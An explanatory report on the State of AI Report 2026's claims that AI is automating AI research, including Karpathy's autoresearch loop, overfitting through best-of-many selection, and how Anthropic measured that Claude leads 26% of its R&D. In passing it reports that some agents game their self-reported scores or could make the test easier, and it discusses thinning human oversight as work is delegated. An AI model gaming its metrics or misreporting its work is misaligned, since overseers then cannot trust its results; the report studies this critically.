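# The State of AI Report 2026 on AI automating AI research

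## What the State of AI Report 2026 says about AI building AI

The State of AI Report is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence that the venture investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, have published since 2018. Each edition is a long slide deck that covers the year's research, business, policy and safety news and ends with predictions, which the next edition grades. The ninth edition, published on 8 October 2026, discusses the use of AI to do AI research, which includes writing the code that trains new models, running the experiments that improve them, and eventually deciding which experiments are worth running. Benaich argues that AI already does part of this work under human direction. He also predicts that within twelve months a team of AI systems following its own plan will outperform human-led research.

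The deck has 244 slides, and Benaich condensed its main points in a launch essay. Both mix reporting with opinion. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary by a Korean community of machine-learning programmers, cautions that the document contains a lot of first-person opinion from an investor. The summary marks those sentences as the author's view.

Benaich invests in AI start-ups and so stands to gain when readers believe that AI is improving quickly. Air Street Capital's page about the publication, *State of AI Report*, describes the firm as a venture fund that puts $500,000 to $10 million at a time into "AI-first companies". In the launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) mentions investing in AI companies since 2013 and names some of the holdings: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey in the passage on robots, and Profluent in the passage on biology.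 The essay cites results from Wayve and Odyssey as signs of progress. It names no leading AI lab among the holdings, so the passage on AI research looks less exposed to this conflict of interest than the one on robots.

### How a model is built, and which parts AI can do

The models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next piece of text in a huge collection. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the usual metric for this stage, the pretraining loss, as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model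 attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

All of this uses compute, meaning processor time. So do the many small experiments that researchers do before a large training run to avoid finding out on the expensive run that an idea was bad.

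AI R&D, or model R&D, is the research and engineering that produces new models, from the first idea to the evaluation of the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results and working out what to try next).

AI has entered this work mostly as agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal, whereas a chatbot only returns an answer. Anthropic's staff used to copy short pieces of code from early chatbots into their own editors. Agents edit whole files, run the code, read the error messages and try again, and they now hand hours of work to other agents.

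AI already does much of the engineering involved in building AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Agents also do repair work that used to occupy experienced people. In one case described by Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same job would take a person two to three days.

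Results in research are more mixed. Anthropic compares the tasks it gives Claude to the stages of an employee's career. A newcomer gets specific tasks, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets only a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior employees decide which problems the team should work on. Anthropic says Claude can find its own method for solving an underspecified engineering problem, and that it matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It still falls well short at choosing goals.

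Evidence from elsewhere shows that agents' abilities are uneven even below that level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents speed up research inside OpenAI. As Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents there completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The agents were better at checking training runs than at some of the hardest programming, so these figures don't fit well with the assumption that coding is solved and judgement comes later.

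In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) roughly list what AI can already do: software engineering relevant to AI research, dataset creation, and open-ended improvement of a score that someone has defined. They find that it cannot yet carry out a whole research project from start to finish. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI the day after Benaich's report came out, they described a test in which agents had to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gain, using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time on experiments. The test was an early version and covered only one technique, so it can't settle how far AI is from independent research in general, but it is a direct attempt to measure the ability that Benaich's prediction depends on.

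Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In a loose sense, this starts as soon as a model helps write the training code for its successor. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. It says "We are not there yet" and adds that the outcome is not inevitable. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by the term.

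### The argument of the launch essay

Benaich writes that AI is "already helping build better AI" and supports this with one figure. By Anthropic's internal index, Claude led 26% of the company's measured model R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. He notes that researchers set the tasks and supervise the execution. According to Anthropic, this use of Claude is speeding up development. Benaich calls AI building AI the branch of AI research that excites him most.

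The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 page that also proposes ways to track how well people oversee AI agents and where a lab's compute goes. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the scale behind the index, which determines what "led" means. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. At level 5, AI works without any human involvement, and none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached that level by August. The 26% is therefore the share of measured work that AI led with people still involved.

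More than 90% of the measured work was at or above the level that Anthropic calls AI collaboration, so AI was also involved in most of the 74% of work outside the 26% figure. The 26% figure depends on which tasks Anthropic sampled and how its own models rated them, and it describes only one company.

The claim about speed rests on different evidence. In the version of Benaich's essay *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026) on the firm's newsletter, the words "speeding up" link to *When AI builds itself*, whose internal data end in the second quarter of 2026. The essay therefore combines an August figure for AI's share of the work with evidence of a speed-up from the spring. A rising share makes a speed-up more plausible but doesn't establish one. AI could lead far more of the work without new models arriving any sooner if people spent the hours they saved checking what the agents produced, and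 Anthropic does report that human code review has become a bottleneck. Both pieces of evidence come from the company whose progress they describe. This is hard to avoid when outsiders can't see the work, but it leaves this part of Benaich's case with no independent source.

The slides feature the percentage prominently. PyTorchKR lists it as the representative figure for "AI progress" in a table of the report's nine topics, although the one-line summary of that topic is about the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. PyTorchKR also noticed that the web pages accompanying the slides attach a note to almost every number explaining what it does not measure. Such a note is particularly appropriate for this percentage.

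Benaich says that autoresearch, a small public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, makes "part of that loop" concrete. An agent works overnight, editing training code, running five-minute experiments on a single graphics processor and keeping the changes that help. This is only part of the loop because somebody has to define the metric before the agent can start. Owen and Bye's inventory uses autoresearch as its example of improving a defined metric.

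Benaich writes that autoresearch automates a useful part of research, but that "sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement remains to be demonstrated". Agents can improve a model's training code, and a lab can use its current models to build the next ones. But nobody has shown a system that keeps producing better successors without people choosing its goals. The essay's evidence supports the view that AI can do powerful work within a research process that humans run, and Benaich claims no more than that.

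The next requirement in the essay is scientific taste, or research taste, which is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and knowing when to give one up. Benaich suggests that models may lack it because published papers mostly record what worked. They leave out the alternatives researchers considered, the failures, and the decisions that led from one attempt to the next, so a model that learns from papers alone may never encounter the judgement it is supposed to acquire. The ambition is for AI to change scientific strategy as AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, changed strategy in Go. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, partly with moves that human experts found baffling at first.

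Anthropic sees the same human advantage but is less sure that progress depends on it. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current models, come years apart, and that most progress between them is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at that work. If Anthropic is right, AI could greatly speed up AI development while people still choose the direction. Benaich's prediction requires more, because AI would also have to choose the direction.

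### The prediction for 2027

The forecast is "An autonomous AI team beats human-led model research on equal time and compute ..." The scorecard page, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), has "setting its agenda" instead, which means the same thing. Benaich writes that the result would help to show whether models can express better research taste than the best researchers.

Benaich presents the prediction as one of nine for the next 12 months, a period that ends about 8 October 2027 if counted from publication. The State of AI Report scorecard gives no closing date and says only that the prediction will be assessed in 2027. Earlier forecasts have been assessed each year, and the scorecard lists 33 of those 69 as hits.

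Benaich's prediction covers only a win over human-led model research, the work of producing better AI models, and both sides must have the same time and compute. Agents can work through the night and try thousands of variations, so an AI team with a far larger budget might win by brute force, which would reveal little about its judgement. A win on a problem picked by the organisers would also fail the condition about the agenda.

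That condition also separates the forecast from the 26% figure. Work at level 4 begins with an instruction from a person, so even if Anthropic's figure rose from 26% to 100% at that level, people would still be deciding what to investigate and the prediction would remain unfulfilled. The August figure shows that AI is quickly taking over more of the execution at one lab. It only indirectly supports the idea that, within a year, an AI team will choose its own research well, and Benaich's remarks about taste treat this as an ability that agents have yet to develop.

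One entry on the same list of nine reads only "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means an AI that can match people at most or all intellectual work, though researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. The State of AI Report scorecard lists the entry under research, alongside the forecast about the autonomous team, without a definition or a test. Other entries describe a specific event, such as an AI-led cyberattack that steals the complete weights of a leading lab's model, or a card company's rule on who pays when an AI agent makes a disputed purchase. Benaich did not include "AGI 2027" among the three predictions he picked for the launch essay, though PyTorchKR put it in the headline.

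## How an AI agent runs model experiments by itself

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, Benaich's example of AI helping to build AI. As Kahn notes in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026), the agent edits 630 lines of training code for a different and much less capable model rather than reworking itself. Karpathy expects every leading lab to do the same with its own models, whose training code is orders of magnitude longer.

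### One night of autoresearch

The agent works on a simplified version of *nanochat*, Karpathy's minimal program for training small chatbots on a budget under $1,000. The simplified version needs one GPU (graphics processor), the type of chip that does most AI training. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) divides the project into three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and nobody changes it. The second holds the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the training loop, and the agent may edit any of it. The third is a page of instructions, which the human edits.

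The human opens a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in the project folder, turns off its requests for permission and tells it to read the instructions. The agent chooses a change to the training code, such as adding layers to the network or altering the optimizer. The script then trains the model for five minutes and prints a score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. According to Karpathy's release post, which Garry's List reproduces, the successful versions accumulate on a separate branch of the project. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

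The score, validation bits per byte (val_bpb), measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which adapts the same training file, gives the formula as the model's total prediction error over all tokens (words or pieces of words) in the validation text, divided by the number of bytes in that text and then by log 2 to convert the result to bits. A score of 1 means the model could in principle compress each eight-bit byte to a single bit. Counting bytes rather than tokens makes scores comparable between models that split text differently, since longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions.

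In a five-minute run, a larger model may learn more from each passage but gets through less text, and the score reflects both effects. The agent is therefore looking for the best model that one particular chip can train in that time. Karpathy warns that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

The human still supplies the goal, the metric, the starting code, the data and the time limit. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses autoresearch as a test task for another research agent, with instructions that specify what the agent may change. It may change the model's design, its size, the optimizer and the training schedule, but not the time limit, the scoring function, the data or the code that splits text into tokens. It also may not install new software. Without such rules, an agent could improve its score by making the test easier.

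Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. AutoML systems mostly use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose what to try. In posts that Kahn quotes, Karpathy replied that a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful. The agent can make changes that nobody listed in advance, but both methods need a result that a computer can score quickly. Karpathy does not expect AI's progress on easily checked work to carry over smoothly to other areas, and said in an interview reported by The Decoder that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

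### Results from Karpathy and others

Several people have run the loop on the original task. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* lists two of Karpathy's own sessions, which started at a score of 0.9979 and ended at 0.9773 and 0.9697. *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes a 24-hour unattended run on a platform from the software company Red Hat, in which the agent kept 29 of its 198 changes. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for eight hours.

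In Karpathy's sessions, the score improved by 2.1% after 89 experiments and 2.8% after 126. It improved by 2.3% after 198 experiments in Belio's and by 2.9% after about 910 in SkyPilot's. The hardware varied, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the available gain comes early. SkyPilot also found that 16 GPUs reached the same best score nine times faster than one GPU, but used nearly twice as much GPU time. Almost all of the cost of SkyPilot's run was for GPU time, at $300, compared with $9 for Claude calls.

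A gain of a few percent on a model trained for five minutes is useful only if it carries over to larger models, and Karpathy has some evidence that it does. The nanochat project keeps a leaderboard for "time to GPT-2", which is how long eight Nvidia H100 GPUs take to train a model that outscores OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests. A private version of autoresearch looked for improvements on a 12-layer model. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the changes it found also worked on a 24-layer model and cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Kahn reports the same 11% speed-up and says the agent found the 20 successful changes in about 700 experiments over two days.

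The previous record on that leaderboard was a larger improvement than the 11%. It cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly by switching to a different training dataset that another contributor had suggested. The public version of autoresearch does not let the agent change the data, so an agent using it could not have found this improvement.

Others have applied the loop to their own problems. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, reported a 19% performance gain after 37 overnight experiments on a model that used company data. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) applies a similar loop to Parameter Golf, a public challenge in which the model must fit into 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight H100s. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* tested teams of agents on Karpathy's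 training file and found that a team whose members deliberated before each run had time for fewer runs.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a much longer run. One agent worked for about ten weeks on an unusual image-recognition network, running roughly 100 experiments one after another and using some 2,400 GPU-hours. A single early idea produced about 80% of the total accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Dozens of hypotheses then brought little progress. The agent began making progress again after the researchers let it search the published literature, but they changed other parts of the set-up at the same time, so they can't attribute the recovery to the literature alone.

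Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the agent's caution on the keep-or-discard rule. An agent that must beat the current best result at every step discards any change that would help only in combination with a later one. They recorded nine human interventions, from the first brief to the decision to stop. The researchers never chose any experiments, but one revised brief offered five example directions, and the agent eventually tried adaptations of all five. This makes it hard to say how much of the later research direction was the agent's own.

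### Why the best of many runs looks too good

Training involves some randomness, so two runs of identical code rarely get the same score. Karpathy trained one version of nanochat seven times and got CORE scores between 0.251 and 0.268. The average, 0.2571, was just above the 0.2565 needed to beat GPT-2, but three of the seven runs fell short, so a single run would not have been enough to tell whether this version beat GPT-2 on average.

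If an agent tries 100 changes in a night and none of them has any effect, the scores differ only by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. A single run has roughly a 1 in 160 chance of doing that well, but the agent made 100 runs and kept the best result.

Karpathy's seven scores have a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the luckiest of 100 identical runs of the old code would score about 0.270. After the agent's improvements, nanochat averaged 0.269, so one lucky run of the old code could look as good as the new code that came out of 700 experiments. Karpathy's result is more convincing than a single lucky run because 0.269 is the average of five runs, which also trained for less time than the old ones. Autoresearch scores runs by val_bpb, which Karpathy finds less noisy than CORE, so lucky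 scores should be less misleading there, but the agent still picks the best of many.

The log of such a night would also show steady progress. The agent compares each score with the best so far. If none of the changes has a real effect, the first still has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score by luck, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and the hundredth has a 1 in 101 chance of beating all the earlier ones. Over a hundred changes, these chances add up to about four apparent improvements.

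By the same calculation, an agent would keep about five of 198 useless changes by luck if it never re-ran its current best version. Belio's agent kept 29, so luck can't explain most of them. Some may still be false improvements, and nobody can tell which from the log alone.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models its size. If the changes' true effects have standard deviation s and the measurement error has standard deviation e, then on average a share s² / (s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the other candidates is real. Half the lead is real when s and e are equal, but nearly all of it is luck when the changes barely differ in quality. An agent that makes small adjustments to good code is probably close to the second case.

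Hu and Tang tested the idea on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When the loop reused the same 16 questions throughout, its final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Autoresearch scores each model on much more text than those 256 questions, so this error is probably smaller there.

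When the loop reuses the same validation data, it gradually selects changes that happen to suit that data, even if training has no randomness. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions in which agents can win medals. When researchers chose each agent's final entry by its score on the hidden test instead of its validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. Real competitors couldn't choose this way, but the difference shows that agents often had a better entry than the one they submitted. Programming errors can also inflate validation scores, and some agents game their self-reported scores.

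Agents may differ in how badly they overfit. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) put Claude Code and Codex in the same loop, with identical instructions, budgets and starting code. The task was to use an imperfect speech-recognition transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited. The subtitle divides agents into "generalizers" and "metric-maximizers", which a validation score alone can't distinguish.

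### How to check a gain

The simplest check is to rerun the winning code several times and leave the original lucky score out of the average. Averaging five runs cuts the random variation by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. At autoresearch's pace, rerunning each of the night's five best changes five times would take just over two hours. The starting code needs to be rerun too, since an unlucky starting score makes every later change look better.

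Repeats can't show whether a change suits only one set of validation data, so checking this requires test data the loop has never used. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but over whole runs these did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

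*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) instead compresses the agent's final strategy into a short description and tests whether the strategy still works. A short description has little room for details that matter only on the validation data. If the strategy fails once compressed, it may have depended on such details.

Some real improvements also disappear at a larger scale. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each time its weights are adjusted, to half a million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent carried decisions from small experiments into larger ones, and they had to tell it to retune the training settings.

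Modal, a cloud computing company, let its agent re-test the five best configurations on eight GPUs each instead of one, and the score improved from 1.34 to 1.14. Eight GPUs process far more text, so the score would probably have improved without any of the agent's changes. A test at larger scale has to run the original code on the same number of GPUs to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of the extra hardware.

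Karpathy's 11% improvement held up in a fairer version of this test, because the old and new code both trained 24-layer models to the same standard. The test covered one doubling in depth, on a model that costs about $48 to train. For frontier models, Karpathy imagines many agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger and larger ones. Each step up costs more, so a lab can afford to test fewer ideas there, and it will tend to pick the ones with the best small-scale scores, which are also the scores most likely to be partly due to luck.

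## How Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26 percent of its research work

Autoresearch automates only the search for a better score. A lab that builds frontier models also has to clean data, repair crashed jobs, design tests, interpret results and decide what to try next. Benaich's 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure how much of all that work AI does at the company.

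Anthropic published the index on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the measurements as groundwork for that plan. Anthropic described its methods so that other labs could use them, and said that the public should know as much as possible of what the labs know about AI development. The page's figures on oversight and compute are not part of the 26% calculation.

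박 (2026) reports in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on the PyTorchKR forum, that Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute wrote the page and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set the direction of the research. Anthropic also held a workshop at which outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements. 박 points out that most published evaluations test what a finished model can do, while these measurements concern how a lab makes its models. The two can differ a lot. For example, a lab may not trust a model with a job it can do, and a benchmark score wouldn't show that.

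### The scale from 0 to 5

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that its entries are far too broad for studying the automation of AI research. The first task O\*NET lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks at a frontier lab, such as monitoring a training run for problems. It rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5, and Anthropic adopted that scale.

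Anthropic illustrates level 4 with a data pipeline, a chain of programs that prepares data, which fails overnight. In the example, as reported in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, and handles any new problems. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The table describes the same job at the other levels.

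| Level | Epoch AI's definition, in brief | The broken pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and repairs the fault alone |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how the work is done | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI suggests a likely cause and drafts a few lines, which the engineer checks and fits into the code |
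| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | The engineer chooses which component to examine, has Claude rewrite it, then decides what to test next |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer hands over the failure report and approves the finished repair |
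| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the failure, repairs it and restarts the pipeline without being asked |

The 26% figure depends on the distinction between levels 3 and 4. Claude may write all of the code at either level, but at level 4 it also makes the decisions along the way, on a job that a person has chosen. Wheatley describes the move from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. This claim is much stronger than the definition supports, because repairing a pipeline counts as AI-led work and involves no choice of research direction. Readers who rely on Wheatley's description could conclude that Claude chooses the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research.

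The definition of level 5, the top of the scale, is also slightly ambiguous. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no" human involvement, whereas IT之家 describes Anthropic's level 5 as work that needs no human at all. Under the stricter wording, a task that a person glances at once would stay at level 4, so Anthropic's finding that no measured work has reached level 5 is a little less informative than it sounds.

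### From 15,000 tasks to a percentage

Anthropic first sampled about 15,000 model R&D tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. IT之家 reports that 378 of the nodes are categories at the finest level, which works out to about 40 sampled tasks per category. The other 164 are broader headings.

The finest level is about six times as detailed as Epoch AI's list. The detail matters because a single rating for a category as broad as "run an experiment" would not accurately describe either launching a job, which agents do well, or deciding whether the result deserves a follow-up, which they do less well. Epoch AI tried to split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, and it split most finely where a task called for research taste.

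Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned the level.

The last step combines the ratings into shares of the total. In August, 26% of the measured work was at level 4, none was at level 5, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above, so level 3 alone accounted for roughly 64% or slightly more.

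The share of work that Claude leads rose at least 26-fold from under 1% in February, but the size of that increase partly reflects where the threshold is. A category contributes nothing to the 26% until it reaches level 4, and then it counts in full. Suppose that the true degree of automation varies across the work in a bell curve, and that the grader rounds to the nearest level, so anything above 3.5 counts as AI-led. If 26% of the work was above 3.5 in August and 90% was above 2.5, the average was about 3.2, with a standard deviation of about half a level. With the same spread, 1% of the work being above 3.5 in February implies an average of about 2.3.

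On these assumptions, the average task moved up about 0.9 of a level in six months. That is still fast, since at that pace a task would cross the whole scale in less than three years. But the change is steadier than the percentages suggest, because a lot of work moved from just below the line to just above it. For the same reason, the percentage could keep rising very quickly for a while even if the underlying change doesn't speed up.

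### What the 26 percent is a percentage of

The denominator is the model R&D that Anthropic sampled, which excludes other company work such as sales and legal. It probably also misses some research, because a sample from written records leaves out work that nobody wrote down. Two researchers discussing a failed idea over lunch may decide the next month's experiments without recording the conversation, while an agent usually leaves a full log of its work. This difference would tend to make AI's share look too large, particularly in the parts of research that depend most on judgement.

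The weights matter at least as much. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks in two categories. Claude leads 90 quick repairs that would each take an engineer an hour, and people lead 10 decisions about what to train next that each take 36 hours. Claude then leads 90% of the work by number of tasks, 50% if the two categories count equally, and 20% if tasks are weighted by the hours people would need. The descriptions of the method by IT之家 and 吕 don't give Anthropic's weights, and without them nobody can convert 26% into hours of human labour, let alone into the number of researchers Claude could replace.

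Other figures from Anthropic show how much the result depends on the unit of measurement. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, or about 86% of the combined hours across the whole company. This is compatible with an AI-led share of 26%, because an engineer can keep several agents busy while directing each of them closely, which is level 3. Claude's share of merged code, already above 80% in May, is also compatible with the 26% figure, because the person who decides what the code should do may not type any of it.

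Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. At level 4, a person is supposed to supervise the work and approve the result. If there is too much output to read, people will approve some results with little or no review, and approval records don't show how carefully anyone looked. Some of the 26% may therefore be closer to level 5 in practice than its rating suggests.

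A more basic objection is that having AI changes what work a company does, which makes the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure. A reader made this objection before the index existed, in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The same reader recalled Clark saying on a podcast that better data on the acceleration of research inside Anthropic was a priority for the year, so the index may be part of Clark's effort to provide that data.

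The index can rise even if AI replaces no human work. Suppose people lead 100 tasks a week, and the lab then gets agents that are cheap enough to run 35 extra experiments nobody would have bothered with before. If the agents lead all 35, AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, while people still lead the same 100. The percentage would be the same whether the extra experiments were very valuable or nearly worthless. This makes the index a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced, but "useless" seems too strong, because it still shows how much a lab has come to delegate, which is important for anyone worried about oversight.

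New kinds of work also complicate the comparison with February, because Anthropic reports ratings for February and August using a list of tasks from July. Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods in different months, since the result depends on which month's purchases they used to choose the basket.

If Anthropic rated February's practices against July's list, the list would include jobs that exist only because agents became good enough to do them, and some of these would have no February counterpart. It would also leave out jobs that people did in February but had dropped by July. A separate list for February would avoid this, but then the two percentages would describe different collections of work. IT之家 and 吕 don't explain how Anthropic handled the earlier months. A good test would be to calculate February's share both ways. If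 both results are around 1%, the choice of list hardly matters.

### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Anthropic acknowledges that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, as 吕 reports, and Epoch AI says the same about its own ratings. Two careful people could disagree about whether an engineer who corrected an agent three times was supervising it or directing it closely. Most of the measured work was at level 3 in August, so even a small bias in drawing this line would change the result noticeably.

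If the grader wrongly promotes one in ten level 3 tasks to level 4 and makes no other mistakes, an observed share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 19%. If it instead wrongly demotes one in ten level 4 tasks, the true share would be about 29%. Wrong promotions change the share more because there are far more level 3 tasks than level 4 tasks. A grader that makes both mistakes at that rate would therefore overstate the share, and the true share would be about 21%.

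The February figure of less than 1% suggests that the grader doesn't rate work as level 4 too readily. If it had raised a tenth of all level 3 work to level 4, it would have classified more than 1% of February's work as AI-led, unless there was very little level 3 work at the time. This reasoning holds only if Anthropic used the same grader and the same kind of evidence for both months. The evidence for August may well be richer, since agents were doing more of the work and documenting it.

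That dependence on documents is itself a problem. In the pipeline example, Claude writes the explanation of the repair. If another copy of Claude then investigates who did what, and a third assigns the level, much of the evidence will have come from the system whose contribution they are judging. Even a grader that doesn't favour Claude can make errors by accepting a tidy written account that leaves out the engineer's suggestion in the corridor.

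Anthropic's commercial and political interests could favor either a high or a low figure. A high figure advertises Claude to customers and supports Amodei's case for a slowdown, which, according to 박, rests partly on the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry. But it may also attract regulators. None of this is evidence that Anthropic adjusted the result, and the company reported zero at the level that would have drawn the most press coverage. Still, outsiders have no way to notice an honest mistake, because the measure depends on a private model reading private records.

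As a remedy, Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and wants them to monitor figures such as this one. 박 says that verifying the index would require a common method and a check of the grader by a third party or another company's model. A rival's model should not be biased towards Claude, but it would use the same records, so it could make the same mistakes about work that the records leave out.

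People would have to check at least some of the ratings by interviewing the engineers who did the work. IT之家 and 吕 mention no such check when describing the index. The check wouldn't need to be large. If evaluators rated 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the grader's answers and disagreed with it on 10%, they would know the overall rate of disagreement to within about four percentage points. They would learn more by sampling extra tasks from levels 3 and 4, where mistakes affect the headline figure. Anthropic would also need to rate the old months again whenever it replaced the grader with a newer Claude, because differences between the graders could otherwise be mistaken for changes in the work.

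METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that outside evaluators can get access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed how much AI accelerates the work, not how much of the work AI leads.

### Whether other labs publish comparable figures

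According to 吕, Anthropic's index is the first quantified disclosure of its kind. The disclosures 吕 describes from other developers, as of mid-September, include no percentage comparable to the 26%.

OpenAI announced in early September that it had reached its milestone of an automated AI research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Deciding what to do reportedly remained the weakest part, and tasks longer than four hours needed frequent human intervention. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks, such as the 46% for tasks of two to four hours, measure how well agents do the tasks they are given, not how much of the company's daily work they lead. That share also depends on how cautious staff are about handing over work and how easy the work they hand over is, so a lab could have a high success rate and a low AI-led share, or the reverse.

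The other disclosures are individual cases. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve produced a circuit design that Google has built into the next generation of TPUs, its own AI chips. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, said that an agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model did most of the work of getting a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, running on Chinese-made chips within two weeks. In both cases, AI helped build the systems that AI runs on. But each company chose a success to report, so these cases don't show how common such work is.

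Anthropic's disclosure may put pressure on its rivals, since a lab that publishes nothing could now seem to be hiding something. But the labs' figures might not be comparable if each lab used its own task list, weights and grader. For example, if every category counted equally, a company that split its repair work into many small categories and its research decisions into a few large ones could report a far higher share than Anthropic for the same behaviour. Anthropic says that comparisons between labs need a uniform method and third-party verification.

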